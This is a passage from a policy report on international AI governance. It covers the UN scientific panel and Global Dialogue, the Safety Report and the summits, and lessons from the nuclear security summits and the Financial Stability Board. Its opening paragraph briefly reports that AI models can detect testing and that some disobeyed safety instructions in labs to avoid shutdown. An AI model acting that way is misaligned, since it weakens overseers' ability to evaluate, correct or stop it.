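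Much of what the panel wrote about advanced AI also appears in the earlier report. AI models can sometimes detect when someone is testing them, some have disobeyed safety instructions in the laboratory to avoid a shutdown, and nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The experts whom Tanner and colleagues brought together also noted that both reports cover job losses, biosecurity, individual autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks.

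The panel added most on how AI affects people far from where companies build it. For example, machine translation in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". In another example, an Indian programme used AI to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. The panel also covered farming, education, the environment and children's rights. A summit on the most capable models would probably not have commissioned much of this work.

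The panel had little time for original analysis. Its members first met in March 2026 and published on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Borrowing from a recent survey of the same research was sensible, but governments should not count the agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation. Bengio worked on both, and the panel's report relies on the earlier one on several points. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026) and will be a better test of how much the two differ.

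### Merge, divide or keep both

The choice was under discussion before the UN panel existed. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The researchers argued that no single process could do everything governments wanted, because wide political participation takes time and favours broad subjects, while rigorous work on fast-moving systems needs a small group of specialists and a narrow question. They recommended that the UN lead a broad assessment of AI and that independent scientists continue a separate one on the risks of advanced AI.

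The present arrangement looks much like that, but nobody has formally divided the subjects. The panel's mandate lets it cover everything in the Safety Report except military matters, and it used that freedom in its first report.

Merging the Safety Report with the panel's work would save effort, because the same few hundred specialists advise governments worldwide. A minister with limited time may also prefer one report to two. The panel, unlike the Safety Report, has been appointed by 117 governments, which makes it harder for a country outside the summits to dismiss its findings as the opinion of a Western club. Governments cannot edit the panel's text, so the scientists would lose less control by merging with the panel than with GPAI.

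A merged report would face the same opposition as the panel and share its expiry date. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, rejects the panel outright. The Assembly could change the panel's terms in the 2027–28 review, and a government that disliked the section on loss of control could use that review to demand a focus on development instead. The Safety Report is vulnerable in a different way, because it depends heavily on British staff and on summit hosts who want it. The two are unlikely to fail at the same time, which is a decent argument for keeping both.

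The panel and the Safety Report can both continue while covering different topics. The panel plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance tools work, and possibly on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. None of these is a main subject of the Safety Report. If the panel kept to such topics and referred readers to the Safety Report for advanced AI, as it already does in places, it would come close to the Carnegie and Oxford proposal without any new agreement. Bengio is in a good position to arrange this because of his jobs on both, but the arrangement may not last after he leaves either one.

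### New York in May, Geneva in June

The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* confirms that the second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. The Swiss summit begins in Geneva on 21 June, just under seven weeks later. The organisers of both will want ministers who deal with AI to attend, and ITU's AI for Good event will compete for those ministers in the same week as the summit.

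Few ministers are likely to make both trips. Roughly 100 of the 163 delegations in July 2026 came without a minister, even though the Dialogue was new and shared a week with two other UN digital events. Nearly every country has an ambassador in New York who can attend at no extra cost. Most governments will find it easiest to leave the Dialogue to their diplomats and send the minister to Geneva. Small and poor countries may skip the summit, because they can take part in New York without paying for flights. The Geneva summit would then lose some of the countries that gave New Delhi its large number of endorsements.

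Conflict between the texts is harder to avoid than conflict between the dates. The second Dialogue has a more ambitious task than the first. Its co-chairs have to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Compact. The resolution sets no deadline before that review, so the talks may still be going on when leaders arrive in Geneva. Governments holding back concessions for the UN text would then have little reason to offer them to Switzerland. If the talks instead finish in May, delegates may simply copy the New York wording into the Geneva declaration.

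Switzerland could reduce the overlap by leaving capacity-building, languages and children's issues to the second Dialogue in New York and using its own summit for advanced AI and company promises. South Korea would be a useful go-between because it hosted the Seoul summit and its ambassador, Jihoon Cha, is co-chairing the second Dialogue with Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis.

The scientific reports could also come out in a convenient order. The panel will present its next report in New York, and *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recommends that the co-chairs use the panel's work to guide their consultations. Publishing a new Safety Report shortly before the Geneva summit would match the timing of earlier editions. But the two teams would have to agree by early 2027 on who covers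 what, or ministers will receive two overlapping surveys within weeks of each other. The UN will also have a new Secretary-General by then, as Guterres's term ends in December 2026.

### Does legitimacy require every state?

The first argument for the UN is that other forums leave out many countries. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report which found that 118 countries took part in none of the main international initiatives on AI, and that only seven, all developed, took part in every one. The scientific panel still used the figure of 118 in July 2026. That figure is probably out of date, because it predates the Paris and New Delhi summits, but over 100 UN members have not endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

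Many governments can neither inspect nor change the AI systems their citizens live with. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Supporters of a UN role argue that if rules on AI are to apply to everyone, everyone should help make them, and that only the UN gives each state an equal place. Several of the experts in the Brookings discussion saw the July meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called it a rare opportunity as other routes to cooperation narrow.

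This is a strong case for having a universal forum but a weaker one for having only that forum, and the UN's own people do not argue for that. Guterres presented the Dialogue as an addition to the work of the OECD and the G7. The co-chairs called the UN a distinctive platform but did not claim it was the only legitimate one. The panel described the AI summits as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" but called a UN platform "one promising option" to complement them. Even that was a fairly political judgement for a panel that is supposed to leave policy to governments.

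An equal seat also gives a country little influence over companies based elsewhere. The panel counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91% of the total. An agreement between the United States and China on how to test such models would matter more for severe risks than a text that 193 countries supported but neither of the two applied. ITU is trying to reach the companies directly through its new AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state and executives from firms such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. However, the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

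The UN's record on speed is mixed, although critics usually add that a body of its size is too slow. More than 21 months passed between the Compact and the first Dialogue, whereas the G7 wrote its code of conduct in five months and the Bletchley governments had an interim scientific report within six. Almost all of the UN's delay came from negotiating terms and choosing people. Once the panel had its members, it published in less than five months, even though they included experts from Iran, Israel, Russia, China and the United States.

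The complaint about breadth is stronger. The Dialogue has seven official topics and two days a year to discuss them, and governments have said that capacity-building comes first. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but also pushes it towards the lowest common denominator. A proposal for severe-risk thresholds would have to compete with broadband, languages and data centres for attention, and any government that feared new rules could ask for more time.

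For work on advanced AI, the panel is therefore more useful to the summits than the Dialogue. It can issue briefs whenever it sees a need, and it has offered to take on new tasks from member states. Governments that meet in Geneva could ask it to review the evidence on the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul and then dropped. The panel could compare the thresholds that companies have set for themselves and report whether anyone outside those companies can check them, but it cannot recommend a threshold because its mandate rules out prescribing policy.

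## Nuclear security: four summits that handed their work to permanent bodies

The UN's two AI bodies are too new to show how well a permanent organisation continues work that began at a summit, but nuclear security has a longer record. Between 2010 and 2016, leaders of around 50 countries met four times to discuss keeping terrorists from obtaining the material for a nuclear bomb. They then passed the work to five existing bodies, including the UN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security. Governments kept most of their summit promises, but the handover achieved much less.

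### Guests, sherpas and an end date

In 2009, US President Barack Obama called for the first summit as part of a plan to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Terrorists are very unlikely to be able to produce either, so the best protection is to guard the existing stocks or get rid of them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) puts these stocks at roughly 2,000 metric tons, in military and civilian programmes. No international inspectors check how well a country guards its material, because governments regard this as a matter of national sovereignty.

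Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations for all four summits, writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that the organisers chose about 50 countries from every continent, which together held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. The guests included India, Israel and Pakistan, which are not parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea, Iran and Belarus never took part, as the Congressional Research Service noted. Obama wanted a group small enough for a real discussion, and the American team wanted to avoid the UN's negotiating procedures, so they held the summits outside the existing bodies.

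This choice had drawbacks. Many diplomats feared that the summits would compete with the organisations already working on nuclear terrorism, and the American team had to assure them that the aim was to strengthen those organisations. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* adds that the organisers first planned for about 25 countries. With 50, the meeting was too big for intimate discussion, yet countries still complained that it was exclusive.

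The preparations followed the sherpa system of the G7 and the G20. According to Diehl, the sherpas met three times before the 2010 summit, and their deputies met separately. Holgate recalls that the sherpas spent much of their time on speaking order, delegation sizes and seating plans, while the deputies dealt with the communiqué, national promises and briefings on the threat.

The Americans planned from early on to end the series. In October 2011, before the second summit, Obama's chief negotiator, Gary Samore, told reporters, "We do not intend to create a permanent institution", according to Arms Control Today's *End of Nuclear Security Summits Mulled*. He thought 2014 was the logical end because the four-year plan would be over, and he wanted the UN and the IAEA to take on the work because they include nearly every country. South Korea's deputy negotiator also expected existing organisations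 to take over but thought it was too early to set a date. The leaders eventually held four summits, in Washington (2010), Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016).

Holgate liked to call the summits a "sprint in the middle of a marathon", and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nuclear Security Summit will leave unfinished work* (2016) observed that the need for quick results seemed by then to have exhausted the participants. The AI summits have neither a planned end date nor an agreed successor.

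### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit ended in a communiqué that every participant had to accept, which limited what it could contain. The organisers therefore also expected each government to bring its own promise, which diplomats called a "house gift". American embassies and senior officials pressed other governments for these in advance and sometimes offered technical help. In 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to give up its highly enriched uranium, enough for about four bombs, and had done so by 2012.

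Governments reported their progress at the next summit, so a leader who made a promise in Washington had a reason to keep it before Seoul. Gill (2020) argued in *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a book on the summits, that meeting every two years also forced participants to keep making new proposals.

From 2012, groups of willing countries also made joint promises, called "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling, transport and employees who might steal material. A country that disliked a promise could stay out without blocking it for the rest. There were 13 gift baskets in Seoul, 14 in The Hague and 21 at the last summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, and 48 of the 53 participating countries joined at least one in 2012.

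Governments seem to have kept most of their national promises. Davenport (2012) reported in *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit* that countries had completed about 80% of the 2010 promises within two years. In 2016 the White House counted over 260 promises from the first three summits and said governments had carried out more than three-quarters of them. Governments made nearly 90 more promises at the fourth summit.

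Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 promises over the four summits, an average of 18 per country. This is the number most people quote, and it is much higher than the White House's, probably because the two counts differed in what they treated as a separate promise. The White House's completion rate therefore should not be applied to the longer list. Each government also chose its own promises, and some may have promised things they were going to do anyway.

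The amount of nuclear material removed is firmer evidence. By April 2016, participants had cleared highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, by removing it or diluting it until it was useless for weapons. Obama said in a press conference published by the White House that the uranium and plutonium together came to more than 3.8 tons, enough for over 150 bombs. Obama's *Fact Sheet* (2016) gives a figure for highly enriched uranium alone over a shorter period, about 450 kilograms from ten countries between March 2014 and the final summit.

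Even 3.8 tons is only about 0.2% of the world's stock, but the summits were meant to reduce the number of places where a thief might find material, and a single research reactor can hold enough to matter. By 2018 only 22 countries had weapons-usable material, down from more than 50 at the peak. The summits did not cause the whole decline, since American programmes to remove such material date back to the collapse of the Soviet Union, but Kutchesfahani and colleagues found that at least eight participating countries eliminated their stocks during the summit years.

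The summits also helped to bring a treaty change into force. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally covered civilian material only while it was moving between countries. A 2005 amendment extended it to domestic storage and use and to sabotage of nuclear facilities, but too few countries had ratified the amendment for it to take effect. More than 80 ratified it between 2009 and 2016, and it took effect on 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit. The countries that ratified it are now legally bound by it whether or not their leaders meet again.

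### The 2016 action plans and the contact group

The leaders ended the series "in this format" in the White House's *Joint Statement—Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) and attached five voluntary action plans, one for each body that was to continue the work:

- the UN, whose Security Council had required all states in 2004 to secure their nuclear material;
- the IAEA, which writes security guidance, trains officials and organises reviews by foreign experts;
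- INTERPOL, which helps police forces cooperate against nuclear smuggling;
- the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a group of more than 80 countries, led by the United States and Russia, that runs training and exercises;
- the Global Partnership, a G7 programme that pays for security projects in other countries.

The summit countries were only some of the members of these organisations, so they could promise to argue for certain things but could not tell the organisations what to do. In the Nuclear Security Summit's *Action Plan in Support of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016), 25 of the 40 numbered actions begin with the word "advocate", and many of those are about work the agency should "continue". A few actions were more demanding, such as the participants' promises to provide reliable funding, invite regular reviews of their own security and publish more of the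 results.

They also tried to keep the sherpas working together. Under the White House's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016), 39 countries, INTERPOL and the UN set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group of senior officials. The group meets every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference, so it needed no new organisation. It follows up on the summits' promises and may recommend another summit. Any country that shares its goals can join.

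### How a summit promise became open to every IAEA member

At The Hague in 2014, 35 countries signed a joint pledge, known as a gift basket, to strengthen nuclear security. They promised to write the aims of the IAEA's voluntary guidance into their national rules, which would make them binding on nuclear operators, and to keep improving their security. That October, the signatories sent the text to the IAEA and asked its secretariat to circulate it to all members, according to the *INFCIRC 869 Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

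The text became an information circular, INFCIRC/869, and any IAEA member could sign up. Circulating a document does not commit the other members to it, so the signatories did not have to negotiate with the whole agency. Jordan became the 36th country to join in November 2015 and the first to do so outside a summit, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Fact Sheet*. China and India followed at the 2016 summit, and Switzerland wrote to the IAEA in February 2020.

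All four of these later signatories had already taken part in the summits, so their signing does not show that the circular attracted outsiders. Kutchesfahani and colleagues also note that little happened after 2016, despite repeated diplomatic pressure on important countries. The circular kept the promise open to new signatories with almost no effort, but countries had less reason to sign once there were no more summits where they could announce it.

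The contact group used the same method. Canada sent the group's principles to the IAEA in October 2016, and Colombia, which was not a founder, responded the following March, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 24 October 2016 received from the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2017).

### What lasted without the leaders

Nearly four years after the last summit, Harvard researchers Roth and Bunn found in *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* that all five bodies had carried out parts of their plans. But most of the items were things the bodies had already been doing or planning.

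| Body | What continued | What fell short |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Guidance, training and 15 expert reviews of countries' security | Its nuclear security division's yearly spending fell from €38 million to €24 million |
| Global Initiative | Exercises and training, with three new members | Little work on guarding nuclear facilities or material |
| Global Partnership | Projects worth tens of millions of dollars | No fund for urgent projects and no new members |
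| INTERPOL | Police training, data collection and many other steps in its plan | An online course remained unfinished |
| UN | Twelve more countries joined its treaty on nuclear terrorism | Few countries attended the treaty's review meeting |

INTERPOL did comparatively well. Roth and Bunn's account suggests this was because its plan closely matched what its staff already hoped to do, and they used it as a guide and as proof that governments supported them. The IAEA had a harder time. Some members that had not been invited to the summits did not want decisions made there to shape the agency's work, so the agency rarely mentioned the summits.

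None of the five bodies took over the summits' most important function, getting governments to decide on new steps. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) had warned a week before the last summit that the habit of making regular promises might disappear. Roth and Bunn found no further international decisions or initiatives on nuclear security in the years that followed. They considered the contact group perhaps the best remaining forum for discussing next steps, but its work was slow without deadlines or access to leaders.

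The organisers had the highest hopes for the IAEA's ministerial meetings on nuclear security. At the December 2016 meeting, ministers read out five-minute statements without discussing them and agreed on a weaker declaration than in 2013. In 2024, after three months of negotiations, they failed to agree on one, as Russia confirmed in its speech to the conference.

In an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues' 2018 report, Holgate wrote that the countries arguing over money, military material and disarmament in 2016 were largely the same ones that had been most active at the summits. Holgate therefore did not see the IAEA's larger membership as the main problem, although it had roughly 170 members and only about 50 countries had attended the summits. Holgate had helped to choose the guests and so had a reason to play down the resentment of those left out. But if the account is right, officials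 went back to their usual positions when their leaders stopped paying attention, and a smaller forum might not have helped much.

The most durable results were those that a country had to achieve only once. After highly enriched uranium has been removed from a reactor, keeping it out does not require another summit, and the treaty amendment is still in force. Work that needs money or attention every year has done worse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) shows slow or stalled progress on basic security practices in most countries with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material, although twelve countries have kept improving and helping others.

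### Russia's absence

Russia, which has the largest stock of nuclear material, attended the first three summits and took highly enriched uranium back from 14 countries. In October 2014 it was the only one of the 53 participants to skip a planning session for the last summit (Reif and Horner, 2014, *Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting*), and it did not attend the summit itself.

Russia objected to the handover itself. Small working groups were preparing guidelines for the UN, the IAEA and the other three bodies, and Russia complained that earlier summit hosts had too much influence over the drafts. A foreign ministry spokesperson said in TASS's *Moscow slams organizers of fourth Nuclear Security Summit* that the plans would impose the views of "a limited group of countries" on organisations with their own ways of making decisions.

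Russia had other reasons to stay away. It had seized Crimea earlier in 2014, and its relations with Washington were deteriorating. Kenneth Luongo, a former American official, told Reif and Horner that Russia had already begun winding down nuclear cooperation in 2013. Still, Russia's complaint about procedure was reasonable, and countries that had never been invited could make it too.

The boycott did not stop practical cooperation straight away. Russia and the United States removed the last highly enriched uranium from Uzbekistan in September 2015, according to the Arms Control Association. The political damage lasted longer, because Russia remained a member of several bodies that were supposed to continue the summits' work. In the 2018 essay, Holgate blamed disappointing progress partly on Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a summit legacy.

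The Global Initiative was especially vulnerable because Russia was its co-chair. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026) reports that it paused after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that the United States and Romania started a replacement. The new forum does not include Russia, China or India. The war caused this split, and Russia might have left even if it had attended the 2016 summit. But the summit countries had given part of their work to a body that could not function unless the United States and Russia cooperated. AI summit work that needed American and Chinese consent would carry a similar risk.

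### How far the comparison with AI holds

The nuclear and AI summits have similar politics. One government started each series outside the existing organisations, each host had great influence, and the promises were voluntary. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul resemble a gift basket from the nuclear summits, because willing companies signed them without waiting for the rest. The nuclear summits suggest that such promises work better when the people who made them have to report back on a fixed date, and that an organisation may be reluctant to take on work from a summit that many of its members did not attend.

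According to Holgate, governments already knew how to improve nuclear security and lacked only the political will to do difficult and expensive things. Summits are good at creating political will. By contrast, governments have not agreed on which risks from advanced AI are too high, so leaders could be committed to acting and still not know what to promise.

Nuclear material can also be measured. The American government treated a country as free of highly enriched uranium if it had less than one kilogram left, and officials could weigh what they removed. There is no comparable unit for the danger of an AI model, and a developer that deletes one copy may have others. House gifts for AI would need to be promises that outsiders can check, such as paying for an AI safety institute or passing a particular law.

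Ownership differs too. States own most of the world's nuclear material, so a president or prime minister could promise to give some up and then order officials to do it. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and a government that makes promises on their behalf has to persuade them or change the law. The Seoul commitments have a poor precedent in the pledges companies made at the industry summits held alongside the nuclear ones, which "appear forgotten", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials* (2025).

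Finally, the nuclear summits had a suitable technical agency to hand their work to. The IAEA was about 60 years old in 2016, as the Belfer Center's *The Nuclear Security Summit and the IAEA* pointed out, and it already had guidance, trained staff and teams of experts who visited facilities. No international body has comparable experience with advanced AI. The OECD does not verify the company reports it collects, and the AI safety institutes belong to individual governments. An AI summit that wanted to hand over technical work would first have to help one of these organisations build the necessary skills.

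## Finance: leaders who direct a standing technical board

The G20 leaders have kept meeting since 2008, whereas the leaders of the nuclear summits handed over their work and stopped. The G20 leaders leave the technical work on finance to a permanent body that reports back to them, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main financial centres. The FSB has fewer than 40 staff and no power to make law, but governments have written many of its recommendations into their own rules. They did this most fully in the years just after the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and have since become slower to adopt them.

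### From a G7 forum to a G20 board

The G7 created the Financial Stability Forum, the FSB's predecessor, after financial crises in Mexico in 1994 and East Asia in 1997–98. In October 1998, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors commissioned a report from Hans Tietmeyer, the president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. They accepted his recommendations in February 1999, according to *The Financial Stability Board I*, from the Australian university UNSW. The Bundesbank's *Financial Stability Board (FSB)* dates the Forum's founding to the same month.

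The Forum's members were mostly rich countries. The crisis of 2007–2008 spread quickly to emerging economies, many of which were not members. The Banque de France gives this lack of geographical balance as the main reason for replacing the Forum. At their London summit in April 2009, the G20 leaders turned the Forum into the FSB, with more members and a broader mandate. They endorsed its charter in Pittsburgh that September.

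Because the leaders enlarged an existing body, they did not have to wait for a new one. The FSB worked for almost four years without a legal form of its own. In Cannes in 2011 the G20 called for it to have "an enduring organisational basis", according to the FSB's own history, and in January 2013 it became an association under Swiss law.

### Members, staff and money

The FSB's latest financial report lists 70 seats (FSB, 2026). Finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories hold 57 of them, and EU institutions hold three. The other ten belong to international organisations, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and to the committees that write standards for banks, insurers and markets. All 19 G20 countries are members, as are Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland, which have important financial sectors but no G20 seats of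 their own. The African Union belongs to the G20 but not to the FSB.

Members meet in a plenary, which decides everything by consensus. The chair, currently Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, is not paid for the role. Russia still has three seats, but its authorities have agreed not to attend meetings for now, so they cannot block decisions as they can in the G20.

The FSB has its office in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use for joint work. In the year to March 2026 the FSB cost 15.2 million Swiss francs, of which the BIS paid 98%. The BIS also provided the building, computers and accounting free of charge. At the end of that year the secretariat had the equivalent of 37.6 full-time staff, most of them from member authorities, on BIS contracts. A team this small is probably enough only because officials in the members' agencies do much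 of the work.

The FSB's hosting agreement with the BIS runs for five years at a time and renews automatically unless one side gives a year's notice. This is safer than the fixed-term agreement under which the OECD once hosted the Global Partnership on AI. But the FSB depends almost completely on one funder, and the current term ends in January 2028.

Under its charter, the FSB's decisions are not binding and do not create "any legal rights or obligations". In this respect it is no stronger than an AI summit. It differs in its membership, which includes the American, Chinese and European authorities that supervise banks. These authorities can write the FSB's recommendations into their own rules.

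### How a leaders' request became law

The bank rules known as Basel III are an example. A bank's capital is the money, mainly from shareholders, that it can lose and still repay its depositors and lenders. Many banks had too little capital before the financial crisis. At the Pittsburgh summit in 2009, the G20 leaders asked for stronger international rules on capital by the end of 2010 and promised to "raise standards together".

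The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision drafted the rules, not the leaders or the FSB. The committee is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that also works from the BIS. In 2010 it published the first two parts, on capital and on keeping enough cash or easily sold assets. The last part followed in 2017 and, among other things, limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by relying on its own estimates of risk.

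Each government then had to put the text into its own law. The EU published its regulation for the final part in June 2024 and applied most of it from January 2025, but has twice postponed the section on trading risks, each time by a year, as JD Supra reports. The United Kingdom plans to start in 2027. American regulators proposed their version in 2023, met strong opposition, and had not set a new timetable by October 2025.

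The Basel Committee also checks whether countries have adopted its rules. Since 2012 it has published a table showing which countries have issued each rule and whether they did so on time. It separately compares national rules with the international text, judges how much any differences matter, and grades each country. The results go to the G20, whose communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, according to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025).

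At the Seoul summit, ministers planned thresholds for severe AI risks, but they had no equivalent of the Basel Committee to write the thresholds and no national agencies that could enforce them.

### How fully governments adopted the reforms

The 2025 review is the most complete account of what happened to the G20's financial reforms. South Africa's G20 presidency asked for it because of concerns that governments were losing interest. The FSB chose Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, to lead it. Quarles and four senior officials compiled 15 years of earlier results and did no new monitoring.

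| Reform | What members had done | Where they lagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III, first parts (2010) | Most had adopted many of the requirements and matched the text closely | Many finished well after the deadline |
| Basel III, final part (2017, due January 2023) | Only a few had yet to finish the rules on loans and the limit on banks' own estimates | No final American rule on trading risks; the EU and UK had postponed theirs |
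| Extra loss-absorbing funds for the largest banks (2015) | All the banks covered were estimated to have enough by 2022 | Brazil had not issued the requirement |
| Derivatives traded outside exchanges (2009) | Rules were in force where the vast majority of trading takes place | No additional member had introduced full reporting in five years |
| Money market funds (2021) | Seven members had new or adjusted rules by early 2024 | The EU, South Africa and the UK were still working on theirs |
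| Crypto-assets (2023) | 93% had rules or plans for them | Few had finished their rules for stablecoins, which are meant to keep a fixed value |

Governments were most thorough in implementing the reforms they agreed soon after the crisis. The review suggests that the memory of the crisis motivated them and that the pandemic later distracted regulators. The gaps in implementing Basel III are also more serious than the number of countries suggests, because they include gaps in the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, which have some of the world's largest banks. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, India, Mexico and Türkiye also had notable gaps.

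Quarles's group called the recent trend a "worrisome slowdown" and estimated that full adoption of Basel III will come nearly 20 years after its start. The FSB had by then begun to shift its effort from writing policy to getting members to carry it out, a change it announced in a letter to the G20 (FSB, 2025). A second report from the same review came out in October 2026 (Bank of Japan, *金融安定理事会による「G20金融規制改革の実施モニタリングレビュー：2026年報告書」の公表について*, 2026).

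The rules that governments did adopt seem to have helped. In 2021 the FSB found that its reforms for the largest banks had made them more resilient and brought society a net benefit, although it was judging its own work. The reforms also helped to contain the banking trouble of 2023. But Credit Suisse, which was on the FSB's list of about 30 of the world's most important banks, collapsed that year. The Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by UBS with public support instead of using the FSB's framework for dealing with failing banks. The FSB nonetheless concluded that the framework was credible.

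### What peer review can and cannot find out

The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes review by other members as an obligation of FSB membership. Some reviews cover one country, and others compare all members on one subject, such as pay or money market funds. The FSB publishes the results and names the countries that have fallen behind. The IMF and the World Bank add their own assessments of national financial systems.

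This check is much stricter than the Hiroshima Process, under which the OECD publishes companies' reports without judging them. The reviewers are officials who do the same job in another country, so they know what to ask. They also have reason to care about the answers, because a badly supervised foreign bank can cause losses in their own markets.

Even so, much of the evidence comes from the governments under review. By 2022 every member had reported having a framework for monitoring risks to the financial system as a whole, but Quarles's group noted that it had not investigated further. The problem is worse for the FSB's own standard on closing or restructuring failing financial firms. The FSB regularly monitors only some of the standard's 12 parts. In 2016 it agreed on a method for assessing compliance in the banking sector, but nine years later nobody had carried out a full assessment.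 The FSB does not publish what it learns about individual large banks, though some national authorities do.

Peer review also has no penalty beyond embarrassment. That may be enough to persuade a small country that wants foreign investors, but it has not made the United States finish Basel III. Publishing the names of governments or companies that missed a deadline would still be an improvement for an AI summit.

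### Why governments went along with it

The financial crisis gave governments a common reason to act, because they had spent large sums rescuing banks and their leaders wanted to avoid doing so again. Switzerland likewise proposed major changes to its rules only after Credit Suisse collapsed. Quarles's group praised the changes but thought it "far from ideal" that a country should need a crisis first.

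The officials who agreed on the reforms also had power over the firms concerned. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can inspect its accounts, order it to raise capital, or shut it down. The agencies that the FSB asked to act therefore already had most of the necessary staff and information, though many still needed new laws, especially for derivatives.

Common rules also benefited the members. Banks need permission from foreign regulators to operate abroad, and those regulators are more likely to give it if they trust the rules in the bank's home country. An earlier FSB report found that differences between countries could discourage or prevent business across borders. Countries also feared that firms would move to wherever the rules were weakest, so a government risked losing less business if it tightened its rules together with the other big financial centres than if it acted alone.

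The same interest can work in the opposite direction when large members delay. The EU, for example, postponed its trading rules more than once while the United States had no final version. The rules would have imposed costs on European banks that their American competitors did not face.

### Countries that follow rules they did not write

Most of the world's countries are not members of the FSB, but it encourages all of them to follow international financial standards. Non-members can ignore these standards in theory, but the IMF and the World Bank use such standards to assess countries' financial systems, and foreign banks and investors take notice of the results. Critics object that these countries are held to rules that were designed for much larger economies and that they had no say in. South Africa is the only African country with a seat. In the secretariat, 72% of staff come from Europe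 and the rest from the Americas and Asia, so none come from Africa.

The FSB involves non-members through six regional consultative groups, where its members meet authorities from about 70 other countries and territories. The groups discuss risks and the FSB's current plans, and held ten in-person meetings in the year to March 2026. In August 2026 the FSB appointed Ayman Al-Sayari, the governor of the Saudi central bank, to advise on how the groups could contribute more (FSB, 2026).

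The FSB's regional groups let non-members raise objections before a recommendation is final, which is more than guests at a G7 summit usually get. But the groups exist partly to promote reforms that members have already agreed on, and only members take part in decisions. The FSB appointed a special adviser, which suggests that it was not satisfied with how much the groups contribute. Around 100 countries are in neither the FSB nor a regional group.

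The FSB responded more fully to the same complaint in 2009, when the G20 gave China, India and other large developing economies their own seats on the board. The countries in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group are in much the same position as those in the FSB's regional groups.

### The FSB's own work on AI

The FSB began with the use of AI by banks and other financial firms, which is clearly within its mandate. In October 2025 it gave the G20 a report on how to monitor that use and the weaknesses it might cause. The American G20 presidency then asked for a set of sound practices (FSB, 2026). The FSB opened a draft for comment in June. By early November, less than a year after the request, it had published 12 practices for firms to consider when they adopt AI (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 ‘sound practices’*).

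The US government made this request even though it opposes new international bodies for AI. It was willing to give an AI task to an existing organisation that had a narrow subject and issued only voluntary advice.

Bailey went further in his letter of 31 August 2026, which G20 finance ministers and central bank governors received just before they met in Asheville, North Carolina. He called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate concern for the financial system. AI could change "the speed, scale and economics" of an attack, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). Many financial firms also rely on the same few technology providers, so one successful attack could affect all of them at once.

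*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey wanted firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" and to be able to rebuild important systems from scratch. The FSB is also studying how firms can safely use frontier models to defend themselves. FSB (2026) warns that investors have borrowed heavily to buy shares at high prices, partly out of optimism about AI, and that this could make a fall in the market worse.

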